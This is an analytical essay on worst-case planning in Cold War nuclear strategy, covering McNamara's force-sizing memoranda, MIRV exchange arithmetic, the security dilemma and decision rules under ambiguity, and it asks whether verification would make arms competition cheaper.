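# Worst-case planning in nuclear strategy, and whether verification makes arms competition cheaper

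## The planner's problem and the case for verification

Worst-case planning, in nuclear strategy, is the practice of choosing forces to cope with the most dangerous capability a rival could plausibly have, even when a lesser one is more likely. American officials defended it during the Cold War by arguing that overrating the Soviet Union and wasting money was a much smaller mistake than underrating it and perhaps losing the country. Supporters of arms control reasoned that if planners assume the worst because they cannot see the other side's forces, reliable information about those forces should let both sides buy fewer weapons and be no less safe. The same reasoning now appears in arguments about competition in advanced AI. People who spent their careers on nuclear policy have disputed nearly every step of it.

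### Deterrence and the force that survives

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making its consequences plainly worse for the attacker than any possible gain. The standard American version comes from US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). McNamara argued that the United States had to be able to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor even after absorbing a surprise attack, and that the aggressor had to believe it could and would.

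A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used. McNamara noted that the phrase could mean merely shooting first, but planners care more about the stricter sense, because a country that can carry out such an attack need not fear retaliation. The obstacle to such an attack is the other side's retaliatory force, which consists of the nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike and still be usable. Deterrence depends on this force, which may be very small even when the arsenal is large, if an enemy could destroy most of the arsenal on the ground.

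According to McNamara's figures, the United States in 1967 had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers underground, 656 more launchers on 41 Polaris submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers. The portion on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. Four hundred of them, if they reached the Soviet Union, would have destroyed over a third of its population and half its industry. To keep the number that got through below 400, an attacker would have had to destroy or block more than four in five of the alert weapons. The planner had to judge whether the Soviet Union could do that, or could become able to in the years the United States would need to build a response, and the size of the American force followed from that judgment.

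Counterforce, the targeting of the other side's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities, has an obvious humane appeal. McNamara (1962), in the *"No Cities" Speech*, offered a broader version as policy, saying that the aim in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's military forces and spare the civilian population. But a missile accurate enough to destroy a silo in retaliation is accurate enough to destroy it in a first strike, and the other side cannot tell from the missile which use is intended. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) had already observed, in *Reciprocal measures for arms stablization*, that weapons able to devastate cities but unable to reach the enemy's strategic forces may be the more stabilizing kind, since they tempt neither side to strike first.

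### Warheads, launchers and multiple warheads

A warhead is the part of a weapon that explodes. A launcher is what sends it: a silo, a submarine's missile tube or, under treaty counting rules, a bomber. The number of warheads can differ considerably from the number of launchers. In September 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the United States had 396 deployed land-based missiles with one warhead each, and 220 deployed submarine missiles with 981 warheads, or about four and a half each. Submarines held a third of the deployed launchers and more than two thirds of the warheads.

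An outside observer cannot tell from a count of a rival's silos how many warheads the missiles inside carry. The Minuteman III originally carried three. The United States cut the load to one to comply with New START (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Putting the other two back on 400 missiles would, in theory, add 800 warheads without any new silos.

Engineers call a missile with several separately aimed warheads "MIRVed", after "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles". The United States developed them because it had too few missiles for its targets. The Soviet Union kept digging silos during the 1960s, and CSIS's *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs* quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's research director at the time, as saying that aim points had come to outnumber Minuteman missiles.

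Multiple warheads also changed the arithmetic of striking first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and that two warheads aimed at a silo destroy it nine times in ten. An attacker who targets every silo uses 200 warheads and destroys about 90 missiles. The general pattern doesn't depend on these exact numbers.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Enemy missiles destroyed | Warheads the victim has left | Warheads the attacker has left |
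|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| 3 | 67 | 90 | 30 | 99 |
| 10 | 20 | 90 | 100 | 800 |

With one warhead per missile, the attacker runs out after aiming at 50 silos and has nothing left, while the enemy still has 55 missiles. With three, the attacker ends up with the advantage. In general, if each missile carries *m* warheads, every warhead the attacker uses destroys an average of 0.9 × *m* ÷ 2 enemy warheads, a figure that passes one between two and three warheads per missile. *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes both sides of this change. The new missiles were better at destroying silos, and they were also more valuable targets.

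The country attacked in the table would fall from 300 warheads to 30, which gives it a reason to launch at the first sign of trouble. This pressure is known as "use them or lose them". *In defense of silo based ICBMs* (2021) describes this familiar argument against silo-based missiles with multiple warheads in order to dispute it, and the example does leave out a great deal. The 30 remaining warheads could still destroy 30 cities. The table also omits submarines, and McNamara put most of the Polaris fleet at sea at all times, so a favorable exchange against silos is not yet a first strike in the strict sense.

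### The security dilemma

Neither government has to want a war for any of this to happen. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gave the classic account of how two countries that are both content with the status quo can still end up arming against each other. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can usually put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and whatever the British intended, a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies.

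Jervis gives an example of this reasoning from inside a government. A 1903 British army memorandum discussed whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if it alone built, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money without changing their relative positions. The memorandum therefore favored building, but it left out the fourth possibility, that neither side would build.

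Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends mainly on how much harm a state would suffer if another state cheated. A state that a single surprise could ruin has to react to faint and ambiguous signs, which frightens others, while a state that could survive being cheated can wait for clearer evidence. Nuclear weapons make a surprise attack potentially ruinous, but they also let a government wait if its retaliatory force is well protected. This is why some American analysts around 1960 held that the United States would be better off if the Soviets protected their missiles against American attack.

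The Pentagon came to recognize the dilemma in its own planning. In a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, McNamara wrote that the Soviets seemed to regard American forces "as we do theirs, as a potential first strike threat", citing the small new missiles that Moscow was placing in hardened and dispersed silos. He wanted American force plans to account for the Soviet interest in a protected retaliatory force.

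### Capabilities and intentions

A planner assessing a rival faces two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about capabilities concerns what weapons the rival has or could soon have, including how many missiles, how accurate they are, and how many warheads each carries. Uncertainty about intentions concerns what the rival's leaders mean to do with them. Scholars disagree about which is the deeper problem. Nelson (2018), in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management*, contrasts two theorists of international politics. John Mearsheimer puts intentions first because doubt about them is what makes weapons threatening. Kenneth Waltz argues that intentions are unknowable and could change tomorrow, so a state must attend to what its rivals can do.

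Working planners have mostly sided with Waltz, for practical reasons. Missiles take years to build and leave evidence that can be photographed, whereas leaders can change their minds instantly and without visible signs. Even a sincere leader cannot bind a successor, which Jervis counts among the basic obstacles to cooperation between states. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Ronald Reagan told Mikhail Gorbachev that "Governments change" when explaining a refusal to accept limits on missile defense. McNamara went further in the 1967 speech, saying that the United States believed the Soviet Union was not seeking a first-strike capability, but that the question was in a sense irrelevant because American forces had to be sufficient either way.

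Planners who rely on capabilities are still guessing about intentions, because they assume in advance that the rival is hostile. And since a weapon ordered today may take most of a decade to enter service, they must plan against the rival's future capabilities, which depend on decisions its leaders have not yet made. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974), a persistent critic of the arms controllers, noted that forecasts beyond what anyone has observed leave the most room for judgment or prejudgment, and can err in either direction.

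### The argument in four links

Monitoring means collecting information about a rival's activities, with or without its cooperation. Verification means using that information to judge whether a rival's declarations are true or whether it is keeping an agreement. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, describes this judgment as essentially political. Arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, to limit it if it comes, or to reduce the costs and risks of preparing for it. This definition follows Schelling and Morton Halperin's of 1961, which Michael Krepon reprints in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009).

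New START lapsed on 5 February 2026, and no treaty has limited US and Russian strategic forces since, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The Russian state news agency РИА Новости (2026) reports in *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* that in mid-November the US envoy to NATO still described a new treaty as only a possibility.

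The case for verification as a way of saving money, and not only of catching cheats, runs as follows.

1. Poor information about a rival's forces leads planners to make worst-case assumptions.
2. Worst-case assumptions lead them to build larger forces than they would otherwise want.
3. The rival sees those forces and answers in kind.
4. Verified information removes the reason for the worst-case assumptions, and so breaks the chain.

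The evidence for this picture comes from people close to the Cold War competition, and Krepon collects much of it in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014). In December 1962 McNamara told President Kennedy that estimates of the nuclear forces the country needed were full of uncertainties, and that the right response was to take the requirement, "double it and buy it". Five years later he warned that a build-up on either side, or even a realistic prospect of one, necessarily triggered a reaction on the other. In 1969 George Rathjens, a defense scientist at MIT, concluded that nobody could curtail the arms race without first reducing each side's uncertainty about the other.

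Each link can fail, though, largely independently of the others. Poor information can cause complacency as well as alarm. Wohlstetter compared the Pentagon's published forecasts of Soviet deployments with what the Soviets later deployed, and in 49 of 51 cases the actual number was above the middle of the forecast range. Forces can also grow for reasons unrelated to fear of the unknown. McNamara complained of pressure "from many directions" to buy any weapon that worked, far beyond what prudence required. A rival's buildup may also not be a response to one's own. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary and a supporter of arms control, thought that the Soviets built up whether the Americans built up or slowed down.

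The hope of saving money depends on the last link, which does not follow from the other three. Information might show that the worst case is the true one, or it might be accurate about this year's missiles but have no bearing on the force the planner fears in ten years. Jervis thought that inspection could ease the security dilemma by calming immediate worries and warning of later dangers, but added that even a perfect system could not guarantee that the other side would not later turn aggressive and arm accordingly. The links therefore need testing one at a time, beginning with whether it is reasonable to plan against the worst case when nobody can assign probabilities to what the rival has.

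## Choosing a force when the probabilities are unknown

Decision theory, the study of how to choose among options with uncertain results, offers a planner several rules, which give different weight to the worst case. An invented example shows how they differ. A country must choose a small, medium or large retaliatory force (S, M or L), costing 5, 10 or 20 units. The rival's threat may turn out to be low, medium or high. S is enough against a low threat, M against a low or medium one, and L against all three. If the force is inadequate, the country loses a further 200 units.

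| Force | Total cost if the threat is low | If middle | If high |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 5 | 205 | 205 |
| M | 10 | 10 | 210 |
| L | 20 | 20 | 20 |

### With probabilities and without

Under expected utility, the standard rule, the planner multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and takes the option with the best total. Suppose the intelligence services estimate the probabilities of the low, middle and high threats at 80, 18 and 2 percent. The expected costs of S, M and L are then 45, 14 and 20, so the planner buys M. This leaves a 2 percent chance of a disaster that would cost 200, which is an expected loss of 4, but removing that risk would cost another 10. L has a lower expected cost than M once the probability of the high threat passes 5 percent.

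Maximin needs no probabilities, because the planner simply picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst cases are 205 for S, 210 for M and 20 for L, so the planner buys L, and would still buy it if the chance of a high threat were one in a million. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates the problem with a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6 and one that yields 15 or 5. A planner using maximin takes the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

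Maximin also ranks S above M, because both fail against a high threat and M costs more. The protection M gives against a middle threat does not affect the ranking. If L were not an option, a maximin planner would buy the smallest force available.

Minimax regret compares each choice with what would have been best in hindsight. A country that bought L and met a low threat would have a regret of 15 units, since S would have been enough, for 5. The largest possible regret is 195 for S, 190 for M and 15 for L, so the planner again buys L. This rule requires knowing how good or bad each outcome is, whereas maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best.

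### Ellsberg's urns

Most planners know less than the expected-utility calculation requires but more than maximin assumes. Daniel Ellsberg, a strategic analyst at the RAND Corporation who also advised the Pentagon on nuclear matters, studied this intermediate case. He called it ambiguity, meaning that the probabilities are unknown or disputed but the chooser is not wholly ignorant.

One of Ellsberg's demonstrations uses two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One urn has 50 of each, and the subject doesn't know the mix in the other. A correct bet on the color of a ball drawn at random wins $100. Most people don't care which color they bet on, but they would rather draw from the urn with the known mix.

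No set of probabilities fits these choices. Preferring the known urn both for a bet on red and for a bet on black implies that each color has less than an even chance in the unknown urn, but the two chances must add up to one. Maximin cannot explain the preference either, because the worst outcome of every bet is to win nothing.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that many reasonable people do not want to follow expected utility in such cases. He put the bets to colleagues as hypothetical questions and gave them time to reconsider, because he wanted their considered judgments. The economist Paul Samuelson gave answers that fitted the theory, but the statistician Leonard Savage, who had written the axioms, gave answers that violated it.

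A few eminent theorists are an unusual sample, but later laboratory experiments found the same pattern among ordinary subjects. People's choices between the urns show that they treat ambiguity differently from risk, where the odds are known, but not that they are right to do so or that caution is the only sensible response. A minority preferred the urn with unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable.

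### Planning against a range of probabilities

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, final version 1989), the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits the majority's choices. Someone with too little information to settle on one set of probabilities considers several. They calculate each option's expected utility under every set, then choose the option whose lowest figure is highest. The rule values a bet on the known urn at its average of $50 and a bet on the unknown urn at $0, because that bet's average could be anything from $0 to $100.

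Suppose the planner trusts the 80 percent figure for a low threat but knows only that the probability of a high threat is between 0 and 10 percent, with the middle threat taking up the rest. The expected cost is 45 for S, between 10 and 30 for M, and 20 for L. The planner compares the highest expected cost of each force, which in this example depends only on the top of the probability range, and so buys L. If the range stopped at 4 percent, the highest expected cost of M would be 18 and the planner would buy M.

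Expected utility and maximin are extreme cases of this rule. It is equivalent to expected utility when the planner considers only one set of probabilities, and to maximin when the planner considers every possible set.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if following this rule. Most of the conditions are standard. An unusual one, uncertainty aversion, is that a person indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one, because mixing can be a hedge. Someone betting on the unknown urn can toss a coin to choose the color and have an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Randomizing between S and M gives a planner no such protection, since both fail against a high threat, so the only available hedge is to buy L.

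The theorem does not determine where the range should end. Two officials looking at the same satellite photographs could end it at 4 percent and 10 percent respectively, buy different forces, and both satisfy all of the theorem's conditions.

Ellsberg's own 1961 proposal averages the expected cost under the best single estimate with the highest expected cost in the range, weighting the estimate by how far the planner trusts it. For M, these two costs are 14 and 30. The planner buys M if the weight on the estimate exceeds 62.5 percent, because the average is then below 20, the cost of L.

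Raising the price of L makes the differences between the rules clearer. Under each rule, the planner switches to a cheaper option once L costs more than a certain amount.

| Rule | Highest price the planner would pay for L |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, high threat at 2 percent | 14 |
| Maxmin expected utility, high threat at 0 to 10 percent | 30 |
| Minimax regret | 107.5 |
| Maximin | 205 |

A maximin planner would pay slightly more for L than the loss from the disaster. A planner using minimax regret would stop at about half that, because this rule counts the money wasted if the high threat never comes. Philosophers who work on precaution disagree about whether a decision rule should count that waste. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke favored minimax regret because it gives weight to forgone benefits, while Hansson defended maximin, arguing that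 taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcome.

### From the battlefield to the budget

Military commanders had practical reasons to use something like maximin. American military doctrine told a commander to choose the course of action with the greatest promise of success given what the enemy was capable of doing. *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) used two battle decisions from the Second World War to compare this doctrine with John von Neumann's theory of games. The doctrine most closely matches the zero-sum game, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. An enemy who can guess the commander's plan will choose the most damaging reply, so the worst case is also likely.

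Even so, Haywood called the doctrine conservative and used game theory to work out what a commander would risk by acting on the enemy's probable intentions instead. Half a century later, Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, found that the Army's decision process had changed little. It still had no official method for assigning numerical values to the outcomes.

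The reasoning is much weaker when applied to peacetime procurement. A rival that builds missiles has to pay for them and would also suffer in a nuclear war, so its gains are not simply the other side's losses. It also chooses its forces under its own budgets and political pressures, so it will not necessarily pick the force its opponent's planners fear most.

### When worst-case choice is defensible

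The best argument for buying L needs only expected utility, not maximin. Moving from M to L costs 10 units, so the move is worthwhile when the probability of a high threat exceeds 10 divided by the loss. That threshold is 5 percent for a loss of 200 and one in two thousand for a loss of 20,000. No intelligence service can tell a probability of one in two thousand from one in a thousand. If underrating the rival could destroy the country, a planner using expected utility will often buy the same force as a planner using maximin. Officials who preferred overrating the Soviet Union to underrating it could justify that preference simply because underrating it risked a much larger loss.

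Long lead times strengthen the case for L. Suppose the planner could buy M now, see a high threat coming, and upgrade in time for another 12 units. Waiting would then cost 10 units in most cases and 22 at worst, with an expected cost of 10.24, while L would cost 20 in every case. Maximin still favors L, because its worst case is 2 units lower, but few finance ministers would choose it. If new missiles take most of a decade to deploy and the threat could mature sooner, the planner cannot count on upgrading in time and has to decide early.

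A government also cannot rely on averages the way an insurer can. An insurer's losses average out over thousands of policies, but a country that is destroyed once has no later rounds in which to recover. Defenders of expected utility reply that their rule also applies to single decisions, and that if ruin is worse than 200, the planner should enter a larger number in the table. This reply has limits, since a planner cannot justify a budget by personal judgment alone, but it is sound because much of the appeal of worst-case choice comes from tables that understate the loss.

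The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, tried to state when maximin is reasonable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his conditions are that the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, faces unacceptable outcomes under the rejected options, and considers only realistic threats. A nuclear planner looking ten years out can usually claim to lack reliable probabilities, and S and M do have unacceptable outcomes. It is harder for the planner to claim to care little about the savings when the forces take a large share of a defense budget. Rival analysts would also disagree about which threats are realistic.

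*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's search for a central principle and argues that several precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better. A planner who accepted this would focus less on which rule to use to set the size of the force and more on warning, spare production capacity and other ways of avoiding danger.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two grounds for pessimism. Aversion to ambiguity leads people to assume unfavorable probabilities when they lack precise ones, while risk avoidance leads them to give worse outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds. The paper argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for precaution. In the example, a planner who knows that the high threat has a 2 percent chance, but weighs it as though it were 6 percent, puts the cost of M at 22 and buys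 L. Better intelligence could change the mind of a planner averse to ambiguity, but this planner already knows the probability.

### Objections and replies

Critics of worst-case planning object that someone can always imagine a worse case. Suppose analysts add a fourth threat that only a force costing 40 could meet. A maximin planner buys that force, and keeps buying as further threats raise the price to 80 and then 160. But if the next threat requires a force costing 320, the planner goes back to S, because every force now either fails in the worst case or costs more than failure, and S is the cheapest. The size of the force therefore depends on where the analysts stop adding threats.

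Defenders of the rule reply that a threat must be plausible before it counts. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that this requirement has several names, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". It stops the escalation, but it requires a judgment of likelihood, and the rule was attractive because it needed none. This judgment is at least coarser than a probability estimate. An analyst may be able to say that Soviet factories could not build a force of a certain size, but not whether a smaller force has a 2 or a 7 percent chance.

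The money could also be spent on other dangers. Spending 10 units to turn M into L removes an expected loss of 4. If spending the same 10 units on conventional forces would remove a 10 percent chance of a different 200-unit disaster, it would remove an expected loss of 20. A planner who takes one danger at a time and guards fully against its worst case can leave the country less safe overall. In principle, the other dangers belong in the same table, but separate offices usually draw up separate tables.

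Martin Peterson raised a more technical objection in 2006, arguing that precise versions of the precautionary principle contradict other sensible rules of choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) gives a general form of the argument. One version of the principle holds that if two options are equally likely to end in catastrophe, neither rules out the other. An ordinary rule of choice holds that, other things being equal, a smaller chance of a bad outcome is better. Suppose two forces are equally likely to fail disastrously and differ only in that one is less likely to run over budget. The ordinary rule permits only that force, while the precautionary principle permits either.

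Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied to Peterson that precaution is meant for cases in which people cannot compare all the likelihoods or values, so the proof does not apply to it. Stewart shows that the contradiction still arises when many of those comparisons cannot be made. A defender of precaution could use cost to break ties between equally dangerous options, as Stewart allows, but Peterson's other result, which Stewart also extends, does not depend on ties. These results count against giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe, but not against maxmin expected utility, which lets a large enough saving outweigh a small enough danger.

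The table also treats the threat as fixed, when a rival that sees L going up may build more in response.

### Negotiators and missing probabilities

Nelson applies the distinction between known and unknown odds to arms control, and says negotiators mostly face uncertainty, in which they lack the probabilities as well as the facts. Intelligence estimates don't fill this gap, because nobody can have much confidence in them. Citing Ellsberg's urns, Nelson argues that people in this position first put off deciding, then fall back on mental shortcuts when they can't delay any longer.

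Worst-case thinking is one of these shortcuts. Another is to imagine a war confined to certain weapons. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed cutting particular missiles as if no others would be fired, and left British and French weapons out of the count. Negotiators also simplify by counting weapons, because their effects are hard to compare. Talks once stalled over how many Soviet SS-20 missiles equaled one American Pershing.

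Nelson thinks these habits produce narrow, short agreements built around numerical ceilings, which are easier to reach but adapt poorly to change. Nelson proposes broader agreements with adjustable obligations and standing commissions to settle disputes, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union set up under their 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. The diagnosis is plausible, but Nelson supports it largely with illustrations, relies on unpublished data at several points, and does not compare negotiators who reasoned from worst cases with those who didn't.

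One of the illustrations complicates the usual link between worst-case thinking and large arsenals. Nelson describes President Eisenhower as so appalled by the prospect of nuclear war that he came to favor cutting American weapons whether or not the Soviets cut theirs. The American stockpile grew enormously during his presidency, so the example is evidence more of his fears than of what the country built. Still, Eisenhower was reasoning from a worst case as much as the Pentagon was. His was the war itself, while a force planner's was a Soviet strike that left the United States unable to retaliate.

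## How worst cases entered intelligence estimates and force plans

On 1 November 1965, McNamara prepared a top-secret draft memorandum for President Johnson, *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), which describes a force planner's worst case in unusual detail. McNamara set the standard that American forces had to meet, then checked them against both the Soviet forces that intelligence expected and a far more dangerous Soviet force that he thought unlikely.

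### Assured destruction

McNamara called the ability to do unacceptable damage even after a surprise attack "assured destruction". He held that the United States had to have it with or without warning, at any stage of a nuclear war, and "regardless of the costs or the difficulties involved", which is close to the language of maximin.

To decide what forces to buy, the Pentagon had to express "unacceptable" damage as a number. The *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian cites a later account by two officials of the time, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith. They said the force had to be able to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. They called this the secretary's judgment, which the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. Their office calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would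 kill 15 percent of the population and destroy 59 percent of industry. With 200 warheads the figures rose to 21 and 72 percent, and each warhead beyond that added less and less.

By those figures, about 200 delivered warheads would have met the standard. In the 1965 memorandum, McNamara calculated the cost of American forces by assuming they had to deliver the equivalent of 400. The requirement therefore included a generous margin before anyone considered a Soviet threat worse than expected.

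### Testing against a threat nobody had seen

Figures for the expected threat came from the National Intelligence Estimates, the agreed judgments of the American intelligence agencies. In 1965 they projected 500 to 800 Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the middle of 1970. McNamara calculated that more than half of American strategic forces would survive even if the Soviets fired all their available missiles at them.

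The Pentagon tested and sized American forces against a "higher-than-expected threat", meaning a Soviet force stronger than the one intelligence projected. McNamara constructed one such threat in stages. He first assumed that the Soviets had as many ICBMs as the top of the intelligence range allowed, which did not endanger assured destruction. He then assumed that the SS-9, their largest new missile, carried multiple warheads. By July 1972 there would be 200 of these missiles with up to 15 warheads each, or up to 3,000 warheads against 1,000 Minuteman silos. They could wipe out the land-based missiles, but the Polaris submarines could still retaliate. Finally, he added a nationwide Soviet missile defense that would have 3,000 reliable interceptors by July 1973.

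Multiple warheads and interceptors were dangerous only in combination, as an invented example shows. Suppose the United States needs 400 warheads to get through, and 500 on land and 400 at sea would survive an ordinary attack. If multiple warheads cut the land-based survivors to 100, 500 would remain in total, which is enough. If interceptors instead stopped 450 of the original 900, 450 would get through, which is also enough. With both, only 500 warheads would survive, interceptors would stop 450 of them, and 50 would get through.

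McNamara wrote that "we have no evidence that they are developing MIRVs", and that the Soviets had apparently done little work on decoys and other means of getting past defenses, which he expected them to develop before MIRVs. He called the extreme case "hypothetical", though possible, and based it on American programs. The United States was well along in developing multiple warheads and had begun work on a long-range interceptor, and he asked what would happen if the Soviets duplicated both. He even assumed that Soviet multiple warheads would enter service on the same date as the American ones.

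He took the case seriously mainly because he feared that warning of Soviet multiple warheads might come too late to get a new American missile ready. American intelligence had usually detected Soviet developments of this kind three or four years before deployment, but he thought the warning this time might be much shorter.

McNamara revised the worst case a year later, in a follow-up memorandum in 1966. He still had no evidence of Soviet multiple warheads, but now assumed 150 SS-9s in fiscal 1973 with six warheads each, or 900 warheads, down from 3,000 the year before. The assumed missile defense was larger, with 2,475 long-range and 1,800 short-range interceptors in fiscal 1972. McNamara estimated the extra cost to the Soviets at about $30 billion over five years, which would have raised their spending on strategic forces by some 40 percent. He added that more extreme threats were possible,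 but that their cost and the state of Soviet technology made them too unlikely to justify further action.

### What the hedges cost

A cost comparison in the 1965 memorandum shows the effect of the worst case. It gives the ten-year cost per thousand pounds of payload, the weight of warheads and related equipment a missile can carry. The "low" Soviet attack destroys 10 percent of the land-based missiles, and the "high" attack 90 percent.

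| Missile | In the inventory ($ million) | On alert and reliable | Surviving a low attack | Surviving a high attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II (land) | 3.1 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 44.0 |
| Improved Capability Missile (land, proposed) | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 38.0 |
| Polaris A-3 (submarine) | 9.2 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| Poseidon (submarine, in development) | 5.6 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

If an attack destroys nine in ten Minuteman missiles, each surviving pound of payload costs ten times as much. An attack on silos does not affect Poseidon missiles on submarines at sea. Against the expected threat, a surviving pound on Poseidon cost two and a half times as much as one on Minuteman, but against the extreme threat it cost less than a third as much. These figures imply that Poseidon became the better buy once the Soviets could destroy about 65 percent of the Minutemen. The comparison left out the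 price of the submarines and silos, because the country had already paid for them.

McNamara therefore recommended developing Poseidon fast enough to have it available in 1970, at a total cost of about $1.1 billion. He also asked for work on penetration aids, such as clouds of metal strips to confuse radar, which he expected to cost less than a tenth of what the Soviets would spend on the defense. He did not ask to deploy either. The money was meant to shorten the delay between seeing the threat and answering it, which is the sensible response when lead times are long and the threat is unlikely.

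The armed services proposed spending $50.5 billion on strategic forces over fiscal years 1967 to 1971, against the $27.3 billion that McNamara recommended. The gap had little to do with whether each side was planning for the worst case. About $21.7 billion of the $23.2 billion difference was for programs to defend the United States itself. The largest were the Nike-X missile defense, at $12 billion, and a new interceptor aircraft, at $6.6 billion. The two sides were only $1.5 billion apart on missiles and bombers. Neither total includes Poseidon's development money, which was in a separate research budget.

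McNamara's worst case even helped him refuse requests. Once he had shown that Poseidon was the best answer to the extreme threat, he could turn down the Air Force's new land-based missile. He was less consistent about bombers, rejecting full development of a new one partly because the existing plan covered the threats "for which we have any current evidence", a test that Poseidon would have failed. He would have argued that only the threat Poseidon answered could take away the country's ability to retaliate.

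The United States soon acted on the hedge. In the 1966 memorandum, McNamara recommended putting Poseidon on 31 submarines, at $3.2 billion over five years, because it was more effective per dollar than Polaris and insured against the higher-than-expected threat. His successor, Clifford, kept the method. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Clifford to President Johnson* (1968), he reported that existing forces were more than adequate against the expected threat, but justified new programs partly by a "Greater-Than-Expected" one. The United States deployed missiles with multiple warheads from 1970. The Soviet Union did not begin flight-testing its own until 1973, and its missile defense reached only 64 launchers around Moscow.

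### How cautious assumptions compound

For the extreme case, McNamara assumed pessimistic values "throughout" for the reliability, explosive power and accuracy of Soviet weapons. He assumed that half of the SS-9 warheads would land within 1,200 feet of their targets, although elsewhere in the memorandum he put that distance at about half a nautical mile, or 3,000 feet, for 1970. He also assumed that American commanders would fire at Soviet cities in order of size without adapting to the defense, and he acknowledged that this overstated the defense's effectiveness.

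Each assumption is defensible alone. But suppose five factors determine how many American warheads get through, and a planner sets each at a level that has only a one-in-ten chance of being as bad or worse in reality. If the factors are independent, the chance that all five turn out that badly is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A president told that every figure is "conservative" may not realize how unlikely the combined case is.

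Suppose each pessimistic value cuts the number of warheads getting through by a fifth. Five such cuts leave 33 percent, so the planner must buy three times as many missiles. A planner who wants a 90 percent chance that the force *as a whole* will be sufficient needs far fewer, because bad luck on one factor will often come with good luck on another. If the errors follow a bell curve in percentage terms, there is a one-in-ten chance that the result will be below 61 percent of the middle estimate, which calls for about 1.65 times as many missiles.

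The figure of 1 in 100,000 overstates the case against such planners in two ways. First, many combinations of errors can produce an equally bad result, such as average accuracy with a huge number of interceptors. On the same bell-curve assumption, the chance that only a third of the expected warheads get through is about 1 in 500. Second, the factors may not be independent. A secret Soviet crash program could improve accuracy, warhead numbers and timing together. If the first factor has a one-in-ten chance of being that bad, and each of the others then has an even chance of being as bad, the combined probability is 1 in 160. A government might well pay to guard against a danger with those odds if it could destroy the country. But the government should know that those are the odds, and it cannot learn them from a list of separately cautious inputs.

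Insuring against worse outcomes also costs more. In the 1965 memorandum, McNamara compared the cost of buying extra missiles in case the existing ones performed worse than planned. Insuring against a fall to 20 percent of their expected effectiveness cost fifteen times as much as insuring against a fall to 80 percent.

### The San Francisco speech

McNamara publicly defended this way of planning in San Francisco in September 1967. He said security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case, and having the ability to cope with it". He wanted conservative estimates of the other side's intentions as well as its capabilities. His only limit on the assumed case was that it be plausible, and he gave no rule for deciding which cases were.

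Supporters of arms control have often quoted another part of the speech, which the military history website Weapons and Warfare summarizes. When McNamara took office in 1961, the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles but had the technology and factories to build many more. Washington could not be sure that it wouldn't, so it ordered large numbers of Minuteman and Polaris missiles. McNamara said that with more accurate information about *planned* Soviet forces, the United States would not have needed as large an arsenal as it had in 1967, but he insisted that the decision had been justified given what he knew.

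This is strong testimony from the official who placed the orders, but it concerns Soviet plans rather than existing forces. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had shown the administration how few missiles the Soviets had, and it kept building anyway. The photographs could not show what the Soviets would order in 1964. Even a stolen copy of their 1961 plans might have misled Washington, because Nikita Khrushchev lost power in 1964 and his successors expanded the missile force enormously. If American officials had known in 1961 that the Soviets would have about 1,500 ICBMs by 1972, it is not clear that they would have bought fewer missiles.

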